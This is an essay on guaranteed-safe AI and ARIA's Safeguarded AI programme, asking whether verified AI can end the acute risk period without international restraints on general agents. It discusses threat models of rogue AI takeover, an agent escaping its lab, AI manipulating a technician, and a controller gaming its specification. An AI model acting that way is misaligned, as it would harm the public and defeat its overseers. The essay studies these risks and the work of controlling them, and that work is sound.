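# Does stabilizing the world with guaranteed-safe AI require international restraints on general AI agents?

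## What guaranteed-safe AI is and what it is meant to stabilize

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which developers deploy a system only with a quantitative, checkable guarantee that its behaviour will stay within agreed limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named and defined the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They based their standard on the rigorous safety certification required for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices.

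David Dalrymple, the first author, launched a programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, the UK's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Beyond making products safer, he hoped verified systems could help end what he calls the acute risk period, the time during which some company, state or individual could build or release an AI system that causes irreversible catastrophe. Stabilizing the world here means reducing that danger to an acceptable level and keeping it there. People who share the worry disagree about whether verified systems can do this alone or only alongside binding limits on everyone else's AI.

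### Three parts, and a power grid

Developers today mostly rely on testing, which can find faults but cannot show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. For stronger assurance, they require a world model, a specification and a verifier. The example below is an AI controller that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. Dalrymple (2024) names grid balancing as a possible early demonstration in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of his ARIA programme, but the figures below are invented.

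The world model is a mathematical description of the AI's environment, detailed enough to work out what would follow from each action. For the grid, it would contain the generators, the lines and their capacities, the way a fault spreads from one line to the next, and the pattern of demand. The model assigns probabilities to some events, such as a line tripping in a storm, which an engineer can estimate from ten years of records. Nobody has a sound probability for what a tired operator or a saboteur will do, so the model lists a set of possible behaviours without weighting them, and the proof has to hold for every one. Engineers can write such a model by hand for an aircraft controller, but for an economy or an ecosystem they would need machine learning to produce much of it and human experts to audit the result.

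The specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable. For the grid, it might require that the controller have at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout within the next 24 hours. One of Dalrymple's sample specifications bounds the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If "causing" is defined the same way, a blackout that a storm would have produced anyway does not count against the controller. The one-in-a-million limit is a political choice, which Dalrymple and his co-authors would ideally leave to collective deliberation.

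The verifier supplies evidence that the controller, acting in the world model, meets the specification. Ideally, this evidence is a proof certificate, a mathematical object that a small trusted program can check. Finding a proof about a neural network may take an enormous search, but a few hundred lines of code can be enough to check one. Much of the approach relies on this difference. Because a faulty proof fails the check no matter who or what produced it, a powerful AI system can do the search even if nobody trusts it. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker evidence when a proof isn't feasible, such as an estimate that converges on the true risk as computation grows.

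In the ARIA design, these parts make up a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI agent act only where its actions provably stay within the agreed limits. Suppose the grid controller proposes to reroute power. The command goes through only if the certificate checks out. Otherwise a backup controller takes over, since the grid can't simply be left without one. The backup performs less well but carries stronger guarantees across a wider range of situations. Engineers can also have it take over when sensor readings drift away from what the world model allows.

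### What the certificate leaves out

A proof about the grid holds relative to the model of the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for what that costs. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved the controller safe in the model for n steps. In the real world it then meets its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the controller acts every five minutes and the model fails at most once in a million steps, the formula gives about 0.9997 for a day of 288 steps. The allowance for modelling error, roughly three in ten thousand, is almost three hundred times as large as the one-in-a-million risk in the specification. Over a year, the formula gives about 0.90. Most of the remaining doubt therefore comes from the model, which no proof checker examines, and it grows the longer the system runs. This is one reason to run such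 a system for a fixed term and then verify it again. The value of ε is itself an estimate.

Critics object that the world may be too complex to model adequately. The framework's defenders answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate modelling is possible. The first answer seems right, though making assumptions explicit does not reduce ε. The second is weaker, because an attacker needs a model good enough for only one plan that works, whereas the definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires a model of every future effect that bears on safety.

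The specification can fail too. A controller told to limit blackouts over the next 24 hours might do so by straining the transformers so that they fail in hour 25. Any measurable stand-in for "harm" tends to diverge from actual harm once a capable system optimises against it, and this problem gets harder as tasks become more open-ended. Engineers routinely specify that a drone must stay in a safe region, but nobody knows how to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. The strategy therefore relies on verified *bounded* AI, meaning systems with a definite task, domain and period of use.

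A certificate also does not show that the specification serves a good purpose. Dalrymple expected the machine-learning part of his programme, if it succeeded, to reduce accidents but make misuse of AI substantially easier, and he planned to keep that work in a secure facility.

Finally, the certificate covers only one system, so it gives no assurance about an AI agent that someone else runs without a world model or gatekeeper. Dalrymple proposed using verified AI to address the danger from such agents directly.

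### The Open Agency Architecture

In *AI Neorealism*, a post on threat models, Dalrymple listed several routes to a catastrophe without recovery. People might use AI to destroy or take over the world, or an AI system might do so on its own. Humans might lose control of the economy through a long series of innocent-looking transactions. Militaries might strike first because they fear each other's AI. His test for a strategy, which he repeated under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, is whether it yields an AI system that helps to "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. He did not conclude that the world needs an AI that shares all human values. His technical plan relied on agreement from the start, and he was optimistic that negotiators could agree on a strategy that passes this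 test. He thought a strategy that fails it would take "unrealistic governance victories" to put into practice.

The Open Agency Architecture was his proposal for passing the test. In 2024 he said the ARIA thesis had made the draft largely outdated, but its steps still clearly show what the strategy would involve.

Work begins with the world model, which AI services draft piece by piece from scientific data and human experts review much as programmers review each other's code. Other AI services help representatives of different stakeholders express their limits in the model's formal language. They also search for futures that respect every stated limit but that people would still hate, to expose gaps in the limits early. Most of the limits are prohibitions. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie give his example of protecting people's hearing by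 keeping sound below 80 decibels, which doesn't require understanding music.

Developers then train candidate policies, or rules for acting, inside the world model, against a simulator that searches for ways each policy could go wrong. The candidates balance the stakeholders' wishes differently. A bargaining program calculates what each party would gain from each policy and picks one that can't be improved for one party without making it worse for another. Formal checking must establish high-confidence bounds on how the policy performs against the safety limits. The stakeholders also receive reports on the policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide by a weighted vote or similar procedure whether to deploy it.

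The chosen policy runs for a limited time and delegates detailed tasks to narrower systems that run for even shorter periods. The time limit has not been settled. Dalrymple's post allows "some number of decades" for the top-level policy, while Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for it and a minute for the narrower systems. This is a large difference because modelling error accumulates over time.

The plan works only if humans can understand a world model good enough for the purpose, a manageable list of limits is enough for safety, and automatic checkers scale up in time. davidad argued that if any of these conditions failed, people would notice before deployment, and the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. Kolly and Segerie reported in 2023 that verification methods had gone from handling networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. Checks on agents trained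 by trial and error, the kind the plan calls for, still worked only in simple environments.

Since then the technical prospects seem to have improved, while the time available and the chances of political agreement have shrunk. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the agency had cancelled a planned machine-learning team because he now expected mainstream models to acquire many of the needed skills soon anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the thesis, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. She turned the programme towards societal resilience, starting with cybersecurity. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple told The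 Guardian, in remarks that appear in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, that the science needed to rely on advanced AI would probably not arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

### Other people's AI

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. A sound bridge protected the people who crossed it even if other towns built bad ones, but people who rely on a verified AI system can still be harmed by an unverified one elsewhere. Suppose a country runs its power grid with a certified controller, and an unverified general AI agent, one that pursues goals by itself across many domains, breaks into the control network from abroad. The controller's safety proof may still hold if its world model allows for that kind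 of intrusion. But the agent can then attack a hospital, a bank or a laboratory that makes DNA to order, none of which the grid's certificate covers. Dalrymple and his co-authors concede that technical solutions do not suffice "if the solutions are not globally implemented".

Verified AI can reduce the danger from outside only if people use it to intervene, and the interventions may have to be drastic. Kolly and Segerie mention "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot as options that the stakeholders might consider. They also say that the plan would require the major AI laboratories to agree to stop developing larger models for at least a year. If they are right, the laboratories would have to accept some restraint before the strategy could produce anything that might replace restraint.

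Restraints can be several different kinds of rule. A ban on a class of systems would forbid a firm from building a large general AI agent. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, a campaign page, calls for a ban of this kind on developing superintelligence. A compute cap would let the firm train the agent but require it to stop at a fixed number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), whether or not it could have proved the result safe. Under a licence requirement, an authority would decide whether to let the firm proceed and could attach conditions.

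Under a ban on deployment without a certificate, the firm may train any agent it likes but must produce a proof before deploying it. This last rule is closest to the thinking behind guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers above some threshold of risk or capability to demonstrate safety, and according to Ammann, ARIA originally aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. But the rule doesn't cover an agent that is stolen from the laboratory or escapes on its own, because the firm never decides to deploy it.

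A government can impose any of these rules at home. They become international restraints when states bind one another to them, and it matters which states take part. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges Britain to lead on global guardrails against loss of control over AI, but makes US and Chinese participation a condition.

There are four views on how verified AI and restraint fit together. The first is that verified AI can end the danger through defence alone, by making the world so hard to attack that unconstrained agents no longer threaten catastrophe. The second is that verified AI makes restraint worth choosing, because states and firms give up less by accepting it when they have safe systems to profit from. ARIA's first thesis offers a game-theoretic model of this claim. The third is that binding restraints must come first, by treaty if possible, because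 dangerous agents will arrive before verified AI is ready to deal with them. The fourth is that restraints are unworkable or harmful, because nobody can reliably define and police the forbidden systems, or because the power to do so would itself be dangerous.

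## The view that verified AI can end the danger through defence alone

On this view, verified AI could protect the world so well that nobody would need to stop anyone else from building unverified agents. The argument has four premises:

1. Verified bounded AI can design the necessary defences, and run them where people can't.
2. Those who build the defences can deploy them without everyone else's consent.
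3. The defences reduce the risk from unrestrained AI to an acceptable level.
4. They are ready before someone releases an agent that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

If all four are true, no government has to define a forbidden system, search for hidden ones or persuade a rival to sign anything. Much of the argument comes from the ARIA thesis. Dalrymple named the defence of humanity against "rogue AIs" as an eventual use of verified systems, and he hoped that within 15 years people could safely release superhuman AI agents. He was not arguing for defence alone, because he wanted this prospect to persuade rival powers to agree on a cautious path in the meantime. But if he was right about the defences, a reader could reasonably ask why anyone would still need the agreement.

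### Preventing dangerous AI and surviving it

"Defence" can mean active prevention, in which a verified system finds dangerous AI and stops it. Such a system might shut down a data centre after detecting that someone is using it to train an agent to design pathogens. Defence can also mean passive resilience, which leaves the agent running but makes its attacks fail. For example, hospital software has no flaws to exploit, filters remove viruses from the air, and factories can produce a vaccine within weeks.

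Dalrymple designed the Open Agency Architecture to carry out some decisive intervention, which Kolly and Segerie call a pivotal process. In the ARIA thesis, he wrote about "civilisational resilience" instead.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a general programme for resilience in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and argued that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filtering, early warning of epidemics and secure software. Firms, volunteers and governments can each do this without waiting for the others. Buterin also favoured the approach because he feared that the alternatives would give a small group control over powerful AI. Verified software fits easily into d/acc, though d/acc doesn't depend on proofs.

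### Can verified AI design the defences?

Dalrymple was optimistic partly because a defensive AI doesn't have to learn everything that humans value. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, he suggested forbidding an AI to cross certain boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. An AI restricted this way probably couldn't cure cancer, which develops inside the body. But he expected it could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, which are among the main things to fear from a rogue AI. He also thought the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

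A later reviewer of the post found the comparison with the collider very implausible and asked for concrete cases. The reviewer did not think anyone could use this method to build and run a provably safe robot factory, and considered such a factory close to the minimum that AI would have to manage to be useful. The example matters because defence depends on factories making vaccines, filters and sensors in large numbers. People could run the factories themselves and use verified AI only for the designs. This avoids much of the objection, but it leaves the defenders slower than an attacker who lets AI run everything.

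Andrew Dickson, who wrote one of the most detailed critiques of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, has a more general objection. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and he argues that any proof about the physical world will really be about a simplified and uncertain model of it. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was correctly designed, but no proof that the craft would land or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson adds that predicting a physical system also takes detailed data about its starting state, which is often impossible to get.

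Nora Ammann, one of the framework's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it doesn't need the true temperature or a full account of the starting state. What it needs is to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps for more besides. Leaving probabilities aside, let R be the set of things the real system could do, M the set of things the model allows, and S the set of outcomes the specification accepts. Then

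if R ⊆ M and M ⊆ S, it follows that R ⊆ S.

A verifier can prove that every outcome a model allows is safe, but no proof can establish that the model includes everything that could happen, because that depends on facts about the world. Engineers can make the model more likely to cover what really happens by having it allow more outcomes, but the more it allows, the harder it is to keep them all safe. A model that allows nearly every outcome would be sound but useless for proving safety.

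Critics doubt that a model can allow for everything that might happen and still be precise enough to be useful. One commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build such overapproximations. The doubt seems justified for biology. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic says that proofs about biological harm would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown. Suppose an AI has to prove that a new vaccine will harm nobody. If its model reflects how little is known, it must allow for so many possible effects that hardly any vaccine would pass. If the modellers leave most of those effects out, the vaccine passes, but nobody knows whether the proof applies to human beings. Regulators approve vaccines on the evidence of trials,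 and an AI could help to design one without proving anything about the body. But then the defence doesn't depend on guaranteed-safe AI, and it has to wait for the trials.

Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in a simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the soft rubber of the bat meeting the ball, but the engineers found that adding three springs to the model was good enough for the robot to beat most humans. This shows that a model doesn't need to include every molecule to produce good performance, but not that such a crude abstraction can support a guarantee. Ammann acknowledges that this one has no certified error bound.

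She would also rely on monitoring, with a backup controller ready to take over. In one design, the verifier checks only that, for the next couple of time steps, the backup could still bring the system back to safety. It doesn't have to prove that the main controller will stay safe forever. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests the model. The commenter who objected to overapproximations thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. The more serious difficulty is that a backup needs a safe state to return to. A power grid usually has one, but there may be none once an engineered virus is spreading between cities.

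Human psychology is harder still. Another commenter asks how anyone would soundly overapproximate it, or write a specification that rules out exploiting it, unless the proposal comes down to "don't build such AIs". This question damages the defence-only view because an attacker can build a manipulative agent anyway and use it to talk a technician into opening a secure system. If the defenders have no verified protection against manipulation, they must either accept the risk or try to stop people from building such agents, which is a restraint.

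The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it solves all AI risk. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other safety work. Even a commenter who dismisses most of the proposals as immature or unworkable thinks the part about software security is worth keeping. So verified AI is most likely to succeed at designing defences in computing, where people build the system and can specify exactly how it should behave. It is much less likely to succeed with defences that depend on biology or on how people react.

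### Whose consent do the defences need?

A hospital can install better software without needing permission from a foreign government or an AI company. This makes passive resilience attractive, but some of it still depends on what other people do. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences, but a pathogen made in a country where companies do supply them can still cross the border. For defences of this kind, protection is only as good as the least careful supplier unless governments agree on a common rule.

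The Open Agency Architecture needs far more agreement. The major laboratories would have to accept a year-long halt to larger models, and Kolly and Segerie add that the halt could last longer if the simulation needs a lot of computation. Training a policy inside a detailed world model is slow and expensive, so a laboratory that skipped this work could reach general AI first, and they warn that the plan could then fail rapidly. The plan also needs AI to write the world model. They think this AI would have to be more capable than one that could publish at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and that an AI that good could already begin to improve itself. They conclude that the plan "demands robust global coordination".

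Dalrymple's roadmap in the post's annex explicitly called for formal commitments from the laboratories by 2028 at the latest, which he called the critical thing, and for an international consortium by 2029. He thought the plan would make such agreements easier to reach because it offers decision-makers a better future to join as well as a danger to avoid. One of the post's two authors later still considered it the only plan that could produce an AI capable of ending the acute risk period, but found international coordination to be an even bigger bottleneck than expected. The best-known plan for active prevention therefore doesn't support the premise that the defenders can succeed without consent.

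A single government or company might get far enough ahead to build the preventive system alone, without international restraints. Its lead would have to last through the slow work of modelling and proof, while competitors used the same time to make their own agents stronger. Hatfield-Dodds calls formal verification uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. If he is right, a developer that relies on verification would be the most likely to lose that lead.

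### When defence becomes restraint

Suppose nevertheless that someone has built the system, and that it is provably bounded, watches for attempts to train dangerous agents, and can disable the computers involved. A company in another country starts a training run, and its machines stop working. For the company, this is a ban, enforced more effectively than most. Yet nobody has asked its government to ratify anything, and there may be no court to hear an appeal.

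The system's operators also have to do most of the work that a treaty would require. They have to define which training runs are dangerous, because a verifier can't check a specification that nobody has written. They then have to detect those runs and decide what to do about developers who hide them. Even a system proven to follow its definition will shut down harmless research if the definition is too broad, and miss a dangerous agent if it is too narrow.

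So the possibility of active prevention doesn't show that restraint is unnecessary. At most, it shows that restraint could be imposed without agreement, and even this is doubtful. Dalrymple wanted the affected parties to bargain over the policy and then vote on whether to deploy it. If the states whose developers lose their freedom take part and accept the result, they have in effect agreed to an international restraint that a machine enforces. If they don't accept it, they may well treat the disabling of their data centres as an attack. A state that expected such an attack could strike first, and the defence would then have caused the kind of conflict it was supposed to prevent.

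A defender of the view could answer that a preventive system could block only the attacks, without interfering with anyone's training runs. If the system intercepts malicious code on its way to the grid, the foreign agent keeps running and its owner loses only the ability to break in. This seems right, since protecting your own network does not restrain anyone in the sense that matters here, unlike disabling someone else's computer. But the more strictly the system limits itself to protecting its own network, the closer it comes to passive resilience, and it then has to withstand every attack that an unrestrained agent can devise.

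Accounts also differ on how long the prevention would have to last. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple hoped to find limits that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until something better was available, and they thought it risky to rely on a partial solution for decades. The later reviewer points out that the proposal doesn't allow AI to automate safety research safely, and concludes that Dalrymple must have meant it as a stable end state. In that case the system would have to keep policing AI development for as long as anyone could build a dangerous agent.

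### How much risk remains, and for how long?

Passive resilience avoids these legitimacy problems, but it has to work against an opponent who picks the target. An invented example shows why people disagree about whether it can. Suppose there are 20 separate routes to a catastrophe, each with a 99 per cent chance of being secure. The chance that all of them are secure is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so an agent that can try every route has about an 18 per cent chance of finding a way through.

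Now suppose instead that an attacker must get past four defences in succession to cause any catastrophe. For a pandemic, these might be the DNA supplier's screening, early detection, air filtering and a fast vaccine. If each stops nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. This is the better case for resilience, and it gives Buterin's programme much of its appeal, because no single defence has to be perfect. But the calculation assumes that the defences fail independently, and a capable agent would look for a way to make them fail together, for example by designing a virus that evades the screening, the tests and the vaccine. Even if the defences did fail independently, the agent could make 10,000 attempts and expect one to succeed.

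ARIA's early demonstrations could not have settled whether defence alone is enough. Dalrymple wanted applications that scientists already understood in principle, that engineers could measure in enough detail, and whose behaviour wasn't too sensitive to starting conditions. During the programme, the safety specifications were to concentrate on harm arising within the controlled system. These choices are sensible for a first test, but a clever attacker comes from outside the system and tries to do something the modellers haven't thought of, so a controller that passes the test may still fail against one.

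Timing is also a problem. One author, looking back on the Open Agency plan, judged that it would probably not be ready in time and worried most about the lack of prototypes. After two years, nobody had publicly shown even the toy version, which would test the method in a simple video-game world. Resilience has an advantage here because it can be introduced piece by piece. A hospital that replaces its vulnerable software is safer that day, whatever happens to the rest of the programme, whereas an active system protects nobody until its world model, proofs and means of intervention all work. ARIA has since moved its own effort towards resilience.

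Even so, the defences that depend on factories, trials and new buildings could take many years, and the agents they are meant to stop would keep improving in the meantime. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin himself wrote that he would prefer to begin with liability rules but, if something stronger proved necessary, would favour the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people more time to prepare.

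## The view that verified AI makes restraint worth choosing

If the defences take longer to build than the race allows, the people racing have to slow down, and on this view verified AI gives them a reason to. A government that gives up unverified general agents still has to run power grids, develop drugs and compete with other economies. If verified systems let it do much of this, it loses less by restraining itself, and the safety it gains may be worth the loss.

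Dalrymple made this argument the "aspirational theory of change" of his ARIA programme. He hoped for adequate defences within 15 years, and until then verified AI would have to yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. If a global scientific consensus formed that both were achievable, he argued, the leading players could agree to use only verified AI until the defences were ready. He argued that this agreement would be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by leaving it while the others stayed.

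A player who accepts these terms might give up 95 per cent of the value of AI for well over a decade, so the terms look terrible at first. Whether anyone should accept them depends on how dangerous the race is and on what the other side will do.

### Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

An invented game shows how more useful verified AI can change what two rivals want. Each chooses either to race, by building unverified general agents, or to restrain itself and use only verified AI. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 40, because either may lose and an accident may destroy both. If both restrain themselves, what each gets depends on how useful verified AI is.

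| Payoff from mutual restraint | Best reply to a rival who restrains itself | Outcome both prefer | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Race (90 against 30) | Both race | Deadlock |
| 60 | Race (90 against 60) | Both restrain | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100 | Restrain (100 against 90) | Both restrain | Stag hunt |

In a deadlock, the two sides have nothing to negotiate, because an agreement would leave both worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would like an agreement, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a promise alone would not stop either from racing. The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, although either could leave to catch a hare. Here each power wants to keep the agreement if it expects the other to. But it is also an equilibrium for both to race, because a power that expects its rival to race gets 40 by racing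 and nothing by holding back.

So in a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other to show restraint. If the rival restrains itself with probability p, the expected payoff is 100p for restraint and 90p + 40(1 − p) for racing, so restraint is better only if p is above 0.8. Two governments could both prefer mutual restraint, and each know that the other does too, but still race because each is only 70 per cent sure that the other will restrain itself.

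Verified AI can lower this threshold by becoming more useful. If mutual restraint is worth R, and R is more than 90, the threshold is 40/(R − 50). It falls to 0.4 when R is 150 but never reaches zero, however large R becomes.

A penalty for racing also lowers the threshold. Suppose a treaty imposes sanctions that reduce any racer's payoff by 30. Racing alone is then worth 60 and mutual racing 10, so if mutual restraint is worth 100, restraint is the better choice whenever p is above 0.2. Penalties can also make up for verified AI that isn't good enough. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 35 would turn the game into a stag hunt with a threshold of 0.5. In the deadlock, though, the two powers would have no reason to set up the penalty, because mutual restraint gives each of them 30, while mutual racing without a penalty gives them 40.

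### ARIA's model

Dalrymple's model has the same structure, but he derived the payoffs from assumptions about the race. Two players each choose a "safe design" or "mainstream" AI, and one wins the race. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance. A player with a safe design has a 5 per cent chance of beating a mainstream rival. The chance of an accident is 0.6 per cent if the winner's design is safe and 50 per cent if it is mainstream.

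An accident gives both players zero. Without an accident, winning with mainstream AI is worth 1 and losing to it is worth 0.1. But Dalrymple assumed that the builders of a safe design would share control and benefits, so a player who lost to one would keep at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets.

The remaining quantity, α, is the fraction of mainstream AI's value that a safe design still delivers. It depends on the number of years T for which the players must hold back, and on the fraction α₀ of unconstrained AI's returns that they earn during those years:

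α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

The discount factor γ makes a pound next year worth slightly less than a pound today. Dalrymple set it at 1/1.0533, using the US central bank's interest rate at the time. The first term is the reduced income during the restraint, and the second is the full income afterwards. For the result he hoped for, T is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9 per cent. The first term comes to about 0.07 and the second to 0.59, so α is about 0.66. Most of the value lies in the years after the restraint ends, which is why a small income during it could be enough.

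Write m for the probability that mainstream AI causes an accident. The assumptions then give these expected payoffs:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | With α ≈ 0.66 and m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.989α | 0.66 |
| Mainstream | Safe | 0.95(1 − m) + 0.049α | 0.51 |
| Safe | Mainstream | 0.050α + 0.095(1 − m) | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | Mainstream | 0.55(1 − m) | 0.28 |

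This is a stag hunt, because a player facing a restrained rival gets 0.66 by holding back and 0.51 by racing. With m at 0.5, the game is a stag hunt when α is above about 0.51, a prisoner's dilemma when α is between about 0.28 and 0.51, and a deadlock when α is lower. Even in the case Dalrymple hopes for, a player expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks the probability that the other will also hold back is above 0.57.

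Dalrymple also plotted how he thought players saw their situation. He thought they currently expected 30 years of research to yield 3 per cent of the value, which makes α about 0.23, a deadlock. After a successful programme, he expected them to believe it would take 13 years and yield 6 per cent, which makes α about 0.54, only just a stag hunt. He expected the reality to be better than either, at 10 years and roughly 17 to 20 per cent. ARIA's job was therefore largely to change beliefs. The programme's three parts were meant to overcome common doubts about whether people can specify safety in the real world, whether a verified controller can outperform an uncertified one, and whether an organisation would use the verified one.

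A text description published with the chart lists the stag-hunt region as 14 years or less and 50 per cent or more, which would exclude both points it places there. The discrepancy arises because the equations give curved borders between the games, with a shorter wait making up for a lower income. Players can wait about 13 years if verified AI yields nothing, about 14 if it yields 5 per cent, and indefinitely if it yields 50 per cent or a little more. The headline conditions of 15 years and 5 per cent are therefore slightly too generous. At exactly those values the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and verified AI would have to yield almost 9 per cent to justify a 15-year wait.

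### How much depends on the assumptions

The result depends most on the assumed danger of mainstream AI. Dalrymple chose 50 per cent because, on a technical argument about uncertainty, it is the "minimally confident" figure when there are only two outcomes. Many people would not accept that figure. As a rough rule, the model makes restraint rational, even against a restrained rival, only if α, the share of the value that a player keeps, is larger than 1 − m, the chance that the race ends without an accident.

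If the accident risk is below about 34 per cent, the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma even if Dalrymple's programme succeeds. A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent would need to keep about 91 per cent of the value to prefer restraint. At Dalrymple's rate of income, the restraint could then last only a little over two years. Such a government might believe that verified AI works and still prefer to race. Changing its mind would require evidence that the race is dangerous, which a successful power-grid controller does not provide. If the risk is above about 93 per cent, each player does better to hold back whatever the other does, so no agreement is needed.

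Patience matters almost as much. Dalrymple repeated the analysis with a discount rate of 1 per cent, which some economists recommend for the distant future. At that rate, a ten-year delay loses so little value that α rises to about 0.92, and the game is a stag hunt once the accident risk exceeds about 9 per cent. A state that plans for its citizens' grandchildren might therefore accept terms that an AI company with impatient investors would refuse, even if both agreed on the facts about the technology. The model does not capture this difference because it gives its two players identical beliefs and interests.

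Suppose that verified AI requires no sacrifice, so that α is 1. Restraint would still be worth choosing only if a player thought the probability that its rival would hold back was above about 0.28. If the rival races, it wins 19 times out of 20, and then either there is an accident or the restrained player gets a tenth of the winner's gains. Even perfect verified AI therefore makes an agreement rational but doesn't remove the need for one. Each side needs some assurance that the other will hold back, from inspections, penalties or a long record of keeping promises. Dalrymple wanted ARIA's open-source tools to let rivals check the certificates of one another's systems, which could provide some of that assurance.

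The conclusion depends heavily on the 5 per cent chance of winning. If a player with a safe design could beat a mainstream rival more than about 37 per cent of the time, in Dalrymple's successful case it should hold back regardless of what the rival did. This would bring the argument close to the view that verified AI is enough by itself. I know of no reason to expect such good odds, because modelling and proof take time, and a racer can skip them.

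### Could a better alternative displace the race?

Proponents of what they call Bounded AI reach a similar conclusion without the equations. They assume that nobody will pause AI development in time or learn in time how to make arbitrarily powerful systems safe. They propose building systems that are very capable in one domain but too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe, and that people can interrupt before any damage spreads. A system for designing drugs, for instance, doesn't need much knowledge of politics or persuasion. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, already fits the description, since it has been useful to biologists and isn't going to take over the world.

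Leading AI companies pursue general superintelligence partly because they think it is the best way to get the benefits of advanced AI. If bounded systems could deliver much of the same benefit with little loss of profit, the race to build superintelligence might lose its appeal. Companies, investors and governments could come to see general agents as an unnecessarily dangerous way to get benefits such as new drugs. Their aims would then change, whereas in ARIA's model only the players' estimates do.

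A critic of the proposal doubted that the world is reasonable enough for it to work, since people who weighed the risks sensibly wouldn't be rushing ahead with technology they barely understand. One of its proponents replied that how people judge risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI they already use, though changing this might not be easy. I find that reply plausible, because a hospital that already relies on a bounded system has less reason to want a general agent than a hospital with no AI system.

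The critic's second objection is harder to answer. Persuading the leading laboratories isn't enough, because as progress continues many others will eventually be able to build a dangerous agent, and every one of them must be persuaded too. A newcomer may have no share in the market for bounded systems, and so little to lose by breaking the restraint that protects it.

ARIA's model has only two players, but it can be extended to more. Suppose that a single racer is enough to spoil the agreement, that rivals decide independently, and that restraint is worthwhile only if the chance that all of them hold back is above 57 per cent. With one rival, a player needs to be more than 57 per cent sure that the rival will hold back. With five, it needs to be about 89 per cent sure of each, and with twenty, about 97 per cent. Better verified AI lowers the confidence needed in each rival, but each additional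 rival raises it.

Verified AI favours restraint only if those who hold back gain more from it than those who race. Google DeepMind makes both AlphaFold and general models, and a company doesn't have to choose between them unless someone makes it choose. In the invented game, suppose an improvement in verified AI raises the value of mutual restraint from 60 to 100. If a lone racer can use the same technology, its payoff may rise from 90 to 130, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

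Bounded AI is least attractive where useful skills are hard to separate from dangerous ones, as in medical research and software engineering. Its proponents also would not use it to automate AI safety research as a whole, because people understand the field too poorly to set reliable bounds, though they would let bounded systems do some subtasks. Anyone who mainly wants the benefits that bounded AI excludes still has a reason to build more general AI.

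### ARIA changes course

The UK could not bring about an international agreement by itself, but Dalrymple planned for ARIA to start building the relationships that one would need. He proposed joint workshops, working groups, research visits and arrangements for sharing safety-critical information, mainly with countries whose researchers are exempt from the UK's security vetting for sensitive subjects. That group includes the United States but not China, so the collaboration would have begun with friendly countries, although one of the main purposes of an agreement would be to prevent a race with China.

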